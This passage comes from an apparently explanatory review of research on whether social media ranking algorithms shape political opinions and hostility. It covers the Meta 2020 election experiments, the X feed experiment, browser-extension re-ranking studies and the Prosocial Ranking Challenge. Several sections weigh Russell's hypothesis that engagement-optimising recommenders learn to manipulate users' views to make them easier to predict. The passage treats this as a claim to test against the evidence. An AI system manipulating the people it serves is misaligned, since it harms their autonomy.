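When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept about 1% of users on a chronological one, which let its own researchers run a test that outsiders cannot. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) compared how far politicians' tweets reached in the two groups. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study found no general tendency for ranking to boost extreme parties more than moderate ones.

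This is stronger evidence than any bot can provide because the study used real users who were randomly assigned to their feeds. The study did not establish why the right gained more. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more engagement. The results also describe Twitter before it became X and rebuilt its ranking system.

There is less evidence about TikTok. The Insider reports that 78% of political recommendations on TikTok in Germany featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. That figure alone does not show that the algorithm favors the party. If AfD supporters post most of the political videos on TikTok, a feed that picked political videos at random would also show mostly AfD content. An audit needs to compare the feed with the political videos available, or with what a different feed would have shown the same accounts. The Insider also describes a study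 which argues that TikTok's design spreads radical content even if viewers would rather not see it. To test whether viewers want to see this content, researchers have to ask them.

Research on YouTube has begun to examine what creators produce as well as what viewers watch. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) studies both and argues that recommendations only partly explain extremism. YouTube could still be partly responsible, because its advertising payments give creators a reason to make extreme videos for an audience that wants them, whatever the recommender does.

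### From exposure to opinion

Audits that use bots measure exposure to videos, but they can't measure how the videos affect people's attitudes, a limit that Haroon and colleagues acknowledge. A person who watches white nationalist videos may be persuaded, bored or disgusted.

The 2020 panel comes closer because it combined viewing records with surveys. The survey found hostile sexism in 2018 among people who watched alternative and extremist channels in 2020, which suggests that the attitude came first. But those people may have been watching similar videos before 2018, and those videos may have contributed to the attitude. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly points out that the panel studies leave open whether recommendations first introduced viewers to this material. To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions,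 researchers need a randomized experiment that also surveys participants about their opinions.

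## Randomized tests of whole feed algorithms

Meta and a team of outside academics ran the largest experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months they replaced some volunteers' usual feed with a different one, and surveyed participants about politics before and after the vote. Other researchers later tested X's feed and an imitation of YouTube. All of these experiments compare whole feeds, so they can show whether a feed changes people's opinions but not which posts are responsible.

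### Three altered feeds on Facebook

Meta advertised the project to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 people, or 1.3%, agreed to take part, according to Prithvi Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Three of the project's experiments altered the feed itself:

1. A chronological feed put the newest posts first.
2. A feed without reshares left out everything that friends, groups or pages had passed on from somebody else.
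3. A feed with fewer like-minded sources ranked down all posts, including non-political ones, from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's estimated politics.

The chronological experiment had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *SPIA’s Guess Serves as Lead Author on Two ‘Science’ Papers Published Today* (2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the like-minded experiment had 23,377 participants, all on Facebook. In both experiments, a control group kept the ordinary feed.

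All three changes altered what people saw on Facebook, and two of them made people use it less.

| On Facebook | Ordinary feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Time on Facebook | (baseline) | 21% less | About 5% less | No significant change |
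| Affective polarization | (baseline) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The 21% figure comes from Eckles (2023), *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, wrote down his guesses before seeing the results and expected a drop of only 8%. He suggests that the decline reinforced itself over the months, because people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and so have less reason to log in.

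The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half, which is evidence that Facebook's ranking amplified incivility. But it also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, because the ordinary feed had been ranking them lower. Removing reshares sharply reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023).

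The like-minded experiment made the largest change in whose posts people saw. On a typical day, participants in the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources, and those with the altered feed saw 92. The replacements came mostly from sources with no clear political leaning, and less often from the other side. Participants with the altered feed also engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

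### How small is "no effect"?

The researchers measured attitudes after the election, when participants had used the altered feeds for six weeks to three months. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data ruled out effects of 0.12 or more on any outcome. The researchers also made 272 estimates of effects in particular groups, such as people with strong ideologies or little political knowledge, and none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

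Eckles reports a 95% confidence interval of −0.005 to +0.030 standard deviations for the effect of removing reshares on affective polarization. The change therefore did little or nothing to reduce hostility, and may have increased it slightly. Tom Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, summarizes the effects in all three experiments as less than 0.03 standard deviations. If the gap in warmth between the parties has a standard deviation of 25 points, that is less than one point on the feeling thermometer.

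An effect of that size might still matter, but the experiments could not reliably have detected it. Eckles had guessed that every effect on survey answers would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. The standard errors were at least 0.01, so a typical confidence interval would be at least 0.04 wide and would often include zero even if the true effect were 0.02. The results rule out the idea that a few months of a different feed would noticeably calm or inflame the average user, but they don't distinguish a tiny effect from none.

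Among the volunteers, the chronological feed reduced news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.061), one of the few statistically significant survey results. The estimate for Facebook users as a whole was less precise and not significant. Removing reshares also reduced the volunteers' news knowledge.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why attitudes did not change. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook, people get information from many other places, and minds are hard to change during a presidential campaign. Neil Malhotra, a political economist who helped lead two of the studies, adds in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) that people with a duller feed find something else to do, such as watching cable television or visiting another website. Participants with chronological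 feeds did spend more time on apps such as TikTok and YouTube. A later experiment from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), removed political ads for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on polarization either.

Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Malhotra thought people had potentially overstated the role of social media, but said this did not mean it had never created polarization. The experiments tested whether changing the feed in the fall of 2020 would reduce polarization among people who already used the platforms, not how those people came to hold their views.

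### The control group's feed changed too

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta also changed the ordinary feed during the experiment. After the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group in the chronological feed study therefore spent part of the study using a feed that restricted such news more than usual. The paper on that study did not report the measures.

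Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary emergency measures caused the whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the share in an ordinary feed without them would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed, and the measures would account for roughly half the apparent benefit of Facebook's algorithm.

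That calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop began around election day, when the experiment was already under way. Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the measures, so nobody outside the company can make a much better estimate.

The paper on the chronological feed had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system, but it did not tell readers that the ranking system had changed partway through. The random assignment remains sound, and the comparison is valid for the two feeds as they ran, but the results are weaker evidence about Facebook in ordinary times. The emergency measures may also have made the control group's feed less inflammatory, which would leave a chronological feed with less to improve. That could help explain why polarization did not fall, though Bagchi and colleagues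 do not show that it does. The other two experiments on Facebook's feed ran during the same election and have the same problem.

The episode also shows how much the researchers depended on the company. The academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta, and had an agreement that Meta could not block publication. But Michael Wagner, a professor the project brought in as an observer, considered the studies rigorous and still concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

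### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". This allowed outside researchers to run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned a few dollars for staying on their assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer and answering a follow-up survey. 4,965 people completed that survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

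Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore measures the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who started with the same feed and kept it. The Meta studies had tested only switching it off.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
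|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those who did not switch | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization. None of the effects of switching it off was statistically significant.

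The index of opinions combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of conservative opinion to about the 55th. In the raw answers, 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33.4% in the first group and 40.9% in the second.

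The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect could be much smaller than the reported estimate. With only about 600 people in each group, an effect much below 0.12 would probably not have reached significance, and studies with such limited power tend to overestimate the effects they find. The finding that switching the algorithm off had no effect is more secure because that sample was three times as large. The published estimate and P value imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift.

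### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see in each feed. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, though liberal posts were roughly twice as common in both feeds.

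Suppose a user sees a post by a conservative activist in the algorithmic feed and follows the activist. If the user later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows everything from followed accounts. The algorithm still affects what the user sees because it influenced which accounts the user follows, even though it no longer chooses the posts.

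The data fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The researchers also checked what both groups would see in chronological order. The feeds of those who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, though this estimate comes from the small group who ran the extension at the end. People who switched the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

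However, the evidence for persistence combines results from people who gained the algorithm with results from different people who lost it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which the experiment did not do.

The two groups also differ in other ways. The "on" result comes entirely from the quarter of participants who had already chosen the chronological feed over the default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently for reasons that a survey doesn't capture, such as a stronger desire for control, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. Most of these users had probably also used the default feed before rejecting it, so the experiment does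 not show how the algorithm affects someone who has just joined X.

Even with those doubts, the X results weaken a common inference from the Meta studies, that ranking has little effect. Nearly everyone in those studies had been using a ranked feed beforehand. If ranking had already shaped which pages they followed and which groups they joined, a few months of chronological order would not undo that, and the experiment would find no change even if the original effect had been large. Nyhan and colleagues had similarly noted that less exposure to like-minded sources might not reduce polarization by as much as more exposure would increase it. But they found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

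The X results weaken the Meta findings on political opinions more than those on affective polarization. Hostility between the parties did not rise when X's algorithm was switched on or fall when it was switched off, so experiments on two very different companies' feeds had the same result on that measure. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) shows that moving particular hostile posts within a feed can change it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also considers the X and Meta findings complementary.

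### Did X's algorithm do what Russell described?

The X experiment is the best evidence so far that a commercial feed algorithm changes people's political opinions, but the change does not look much like the one in Russell's argument. If a feed pushes people toward whichever extreme makes their clicks easier to predict, people on the left should move further left and people on the right further right. On X, the average opinion moved in one direction. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for nearly all of the shift, while Democrats hardly changed, though Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

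The estimated effect on the separate measure of partisanship and affective polarization was almost exactly zero. That measure should have risen if some users had moved left while others moved right, even though those movements might have canceled out in the index average.

Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in the chronological feeds of Democrats on X and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, posts from the other side drove partisans further toward their own side. Democrats with X's algorithmic feed saw modestly more of these posts for seven weeks and showed no clear reaction.

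One finding that does fit Russell's picture is that the algorithm showed both groups more posts from activists on their own side. But a myopic ranker would do the same if those posts got more engagement right away. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so immediate engagement could explain much of what the algorithm chose. Quattrociocchi reads the change in opinions as a by-product of ranking for attention. That summer, the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative, but in another country or year they might not be.

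Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants, and Elon Musk had bought X the previous fall. His preferences may have affected the size of the tilt, but they aren't needed to explain its direction. Twitter's own experiment, which began in 2016, had already found that ranking favored the mainstream right in most of the countries studied.

The experiment supports the prediction of attitude change and counts against polarization on X over the seven weeks, but it does not show whether X's algorithm had learned to manipulate users. A system could in principle gain from moving people in only one direction, if users with views in that direction were more active. The experiment did not measure whether users' responses became easier to predict after seven weeks, or whether the system had given up engagement early on to bring that about. Researchers would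 need both measurements to test for learned manipulation.

### A copy of YouTube with a tilt

Experimenters cannot alter the recommendations on YouTube itself, so Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a video site that resembled it. They filled the site with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and with recommendations collected from YouTube. Across three experiments with 7,851 people, the procedure was as follows:

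1. Participants answered questions about their political attitudes.
2. A week later they went to the site, where the researchers had randomly chosen a first video and one of two recommendation systems for them.
3. After each video, which they could watch or skip, they chose the next from four recommendations. The "slanted" system mostly offered videos on the same side as the last one, while the "balanced" system offered an equal mix of both sides.
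4. After up to five videos, they took a second survey.

Earlier experiments on persuasion typically made everyone watch the same video. This shows how the average person would react to a partisan video, but on a real platform many of those people would have chosen something else. This design addresses that problem by letting people choose among the videos the algorithm offered.

The slanted system changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but it did not substantially change their views on the policy, their hostility toward the other party or their trust in the media. Liu and colleagues made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so their results are also relevant to the worry that YouTube was worse before it changed its algorithm in 2019. If an exaggerated slant has little effect on these attitudes in one sitting, a milder one probably has little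 effect as well.

Participants watched only five videos in a single sitting, while the rabbit-hole story is about months of viewing in which each step makes the next one feel normal. Liu and colleagues say they cannot exclude effects from long exposure or on a small number of susceptible people. They also found that academic experiments have practical limits on how small an effect they can detect.

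Liu and colleagues also describe a longer study by Haroon and colleagues of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges got them to watch more balanced news, again without a detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Effects that these experiments would miss

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, and many of the participants had already been using social media for years. A feed that shifted people by an undetectable amount every three months could shift them a long way over a decade if the changes added up, but none of the experiments shows whether they would. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments, and for experiments on new users, because their own could not capture the cumulative effects of years on Facebook.

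Averages are also a poor measure of rare effects. Suppose a feed turned one user in 5,000 into a violent extremist and did not affect anyone else. A study with 12,000 people in each group would include about two or three such cases, too few to measurably change the average attitude. Across the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, the same rate would produce about 46,000 extremists. The subgroup tests in the Meta studies make broad differences less likely, but they could not detect an effect on such a small group unless the researchers knew beforehand who was in it.

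The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few people. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through a ranked one. As with any A/B test, changes in what people post would have reached both groups. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* points out this limitation in the Meta experiment on the chronological feed.

Ravi Iyer, who spent more than four years trying to improve Facebook's effects on society, considers this the most serious gap. In *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, he and a co-author argue that the strongest criticism of engagement ranking is that it gives people a reason to produce divisive content, which may increase polarization in the long run. The Meta studies did not test this criticism.

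Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, tried to estimate the total effect of social media. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, while the effect measured in experiments was less than 0.03 standard deviations. But the experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15% for six weeks, and didn't change the feeds of their friends and family. After rough adjustments for duration, breadth and similar factors, Cunningham guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

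Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, a little over half of the national increase. Cunningham says the results are even consistent with social media having caused the whole increase, but that would require multiplying 0.03 by nearly 40. The 0.03 is also only an upper limit, and if the true experimental effect is zero, the scaled-up effect is zero too. The calculation shows how little the experiments constrain the total effect. Cunningham uses other kinds of evidence to argue that social media was probably not the main cause.

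*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses counterfactual analysis instead of an experiment to estimate how a chronological feed would change an online debate as a whole. It finds a consistent fall in segregation, meaning the debate would be less divided into separate camps. The paper contrasts this with the X experiment, in which switching to the chronological feed did not reduce affective polarization. Both findings could be true, since people may talk to the other side more often without liking it any better.

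## Randomized tests of re-ranking particular posts

The experiments at Meta and on X changed whole feeds. A more precise test re-ranks only the posts suspected of causing harm, such as attacks on the other party, and leaves the rest of the feed alone. Until recently, only the platforms could run such a test, because they controlled the ranking.

### Re-ranking in the browser

Researchers now get around this with a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or a similar browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe how theirs works on X:

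1. The participant opens the "For You" feed on a computer, and the extension intercepts the posts before they appear on the screen.
2. The extension sends them to the researchers' server, where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scores the political ones.
3. The server moves certain posts up or down and returns the feed to the browser.

This adds about three seconds when the feed first loads. The control group has the same delay, so a slower feed cannot explain a difference between the groups. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the team has released its code for others to use.

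*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), an earlier laboratory study, had suggested that re-ranking posts might reduce partisan animosity. Participants saw a fixed feed instead of their own. Those whose feed moved antidemocratic posts down had 0.25 standard deviations less animosity toward the other party than those shown an engagement-ranked feed, and those whose feed replaced the posts had 0.20 less. Putting warnings on the posts backfired among conservatives.

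### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The final version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in Science in November 2025. The language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

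The 1,256 people who finished the study took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. For the first three days, nobody's feed was altered. For the next seven, one treatment group had hostile posts moved far down the feed. The other had extra hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, inserted at random positions. The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

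| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for warmth after the experiment barely exclude zero. They run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the group that saw more, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, which is better evidence than either result alone. Participants were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had not noticed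 the extension affecting their experience of X. The researchers found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently.

Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, which is half of affective polarization as researchers usually define it. They last surveyed people the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in the surveys within the feed. When participants looked back on the week afterward, the groups did not differ significantly.

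Walter Quattrociocchi suggests a reason this experiment found an effect on hostility when the Meta studies had not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), he says that changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable impact. The amount of politics in people's feeds may also matter. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, and politics made up 32% of what the remaining participants saw, several times the share for the median Facebook user in the Meta studies. Most of those Facebook users may have had few political insults in their feeds to remove.

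### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger experiment tested whether re-ranking still works over months and on other platforms. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used those sites on a computer. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in the control group.

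Several of the rankers promote bridging content, meaning posts that people on opposing political sides both tend to value. Diverse Approval does so most directly. A language model estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, and the lower estimate becomes the post's bridging score. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans therefore scores lower than a post rated 3 for both, even though its average rating is higher. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that scored at least 3. X's Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, rely on a similar test of agreement between people who usually disagree.

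Uprank Bridging re-ranked posts by tone instead. It used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded this arm, to move up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A variant also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, which made up at most 15% of what a person saw.

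| Ranker | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Quality of experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | +0.32† |

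† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The pooled fall in affective polarization would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. The change equals about two and a half years of that growth, but only about 6% of the 24 degrees added over the 40 years.

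Participants became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about the same amount, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Some of the "depolarization" may therefore be disappointment with one's own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, or news knowledge, which did not improve even with Add News.

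Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something they considered bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued. The ranker that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization without significantly worsening reported experiences.

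The results support bridging less strongly than they may appear to. Neither Diverse Approval nor Uprank Bridging significantly reduced polarization, and the two rankers that did so also demoted toxic posts or added news. However, the differences between the rankers are small enough that they could be due to chance, and all five estimates point toward less polarization.

### How solid is the average?

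Stray and colleagues decided to pool the five rankers before they saw any results, which gave the experiment more statistical power. The pooled estimate is evidence on whether informed researchers can reduce polarization by changing a feed, but it does not show which algorithm a platform should adopt.

They had also planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be about 40%. A strict correction for ten tests would require a P value below 0.005. Based on the published estimates, the result for poorer experiences (P about 0.002) would pass and the result for polarization (P about 0.02) would fail. The evidence that these feeds slightly worsened people's experiences is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility. The 1.5-degree change on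 the thermometer is also not quite significant at the 5% level. Only the wider index, which adds questions about having friends in each party, is significant.

Many people dropped out. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the dropouts probably did not cause the result. But people who stay for months in a study that pays $5 per follow-up survey may react to a feed differently from other people.

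The treatment was also small. Participants used the three sites on their computers for an average of about eight and a half minutes a day, although more than half said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day. They still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed on every device, partly because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with an extension that changes a few thousand people's feeds.

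X may account for much of the effect. Among participants who had not used X on their computers before the treatment, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 standard deviations and was not significant. But that group was about half the sample, and when the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate was again 0.027.

The experiment lasted several months, but the estimated change was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. If a calmer feed reduced hostility by a further two degrees every week, the change would have been much larger. The two experiments used different treatments and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that small effects keep adding up.

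### Changing hostility and causing it

These experiments show that the content of a feed can make people more or less hostile, but not that existing algorithms caused the hostility people already had. Piccardi and colleagues compared X's ordinary feed with a version with nearly all the hostile posts cleared from near the top. To measure the algorithm's contribution, they would have needed to know how many hostile posts people would have seen without it.

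Suppose 8% of the posts in a chronological feed are hostile, and X's ranking raises that to 10%. The extension cuts it to 1%, and people's feelings warm by 2.1 degrees. X's ranking accounts for two of the nine percentage points removed, so if the effect is proportional to the number of hostile posts, the ranking accounts for about half a degree. People would have seen the other hostile posts in a chronological feed too, because the accounts they follow wrote or shared them.

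The algorithm probably contributes at least slightly to affective polarization. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people tweets with more animosity toward the other side than a chronological feed did, by 0.24 standard deviations. Researchers who switched X's algorithm on or off measured no change in affective polarization, but a change of half a degree would have been far too small for their experiment to detect, at only about 0.02 standard deviations on a typical thermometer scale. Their result is therefore compatible with a small contribution from the algorithm.

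The experiments also support one part of Russell's argument, that a feed can change how its users feel. For a system to benefit from this, the changed feelings must also raise its later score. Neither experiment tested that separately, because each measured engagement while the feed was altered. If people spent more time on X, they may have been responding to the posts they saw rather than to any change in their politics.

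### Does profit require division?

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side were particularly effective at drawing comments and reactions, especially angry ones. This is a good reason to think, as critics often do, that platforms would lose money if they made their feeds less hostile. But a post that draws many comments doesn't necessarily keep people on the site longer, since some readers may argue with it while others close the app.

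*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how toxic posts affect use. A browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. This is the best evidence that toxic posts make platforms money, because these platforms earn most of their money from advertising. But the study hid posts rather than re-ranking them, so some of the decline may have come from people having less to read.

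The results from re-ranking are more mixed. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 paper found no statistically significant change in time on X, sessions, reposts or likes, although the differences tended in the direction critics would expect. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. The 2024 paper also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones without losing much engagement.

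In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reported active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These are changes of roughly 7%, 11% and 11% relative to typical use on a computer. Across the three sites, people spent about 2% less time, which was not significant at the 5% level. The extension did not record whether they made up the difference on their phones.

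The pooled figure makes the rise in time on X look more general than it was. Averaging the five rankers' separate estimates gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes, and the reported totals for every platform are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone. This is possibly because the statistical model compares people by when their treatment started, and the other three rankers started about a month later. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth. The evidence for a gain is strongest for the ranker that demoted toxic posts, where people spent an extra half minute a day on X and polarization fell significantly.

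The belief that less division always means less engagement is therefore wrong for at least one ranker on X in 2024. X's algorithm was not getting all the engagement it could, so an improved feed could be both calmer and more engaging. Similarly, activity on Facebook did not fall after the company decided in 2020 to stop rewarding angry reactions. But the losses on Facebook and Reddit, and the fall in advertising when toxic posts disappeared, mean that some improvements would cost a company money. Stray and colleagues could not say how much, because they measured time and activity, not revenue.

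Newer platforms may make such trade-offs easier to study. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own ranking systems, so researchers do not have to intercept a feed in the browser (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, *Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026). One study on Bluesky compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with an algorithm that diversifies how extreme the posts are (Northwestern University, *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content*, 2026). Both alternatives showed people less toxic political content without making their overall experience worse.

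## Surveys and choice experiments on what users want from feeds

Altman's version of the example depends on only one of the six predictions, proxy failure, which is the claim that engagement ranking shows people things they would not choose on reflection. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. An engagement ranker learns from revealed preferences. If the two differ, the ranker may have inferred the wrong preferences or users may have described their own inaccurately, so a survey alone cannot show whether proxy failure has occurred.

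### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and five colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for the audit reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

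What users want from feeds matters because a comparison of feeds can be interpreted in two ways. If Twitter's ranking favors the angriest tweets from the accounts someone follows, it may be exploiting a weakness for outrage, or it may be showing tweets the person prefers but had no way to ask for.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) | All tweets | Political tweets |
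|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

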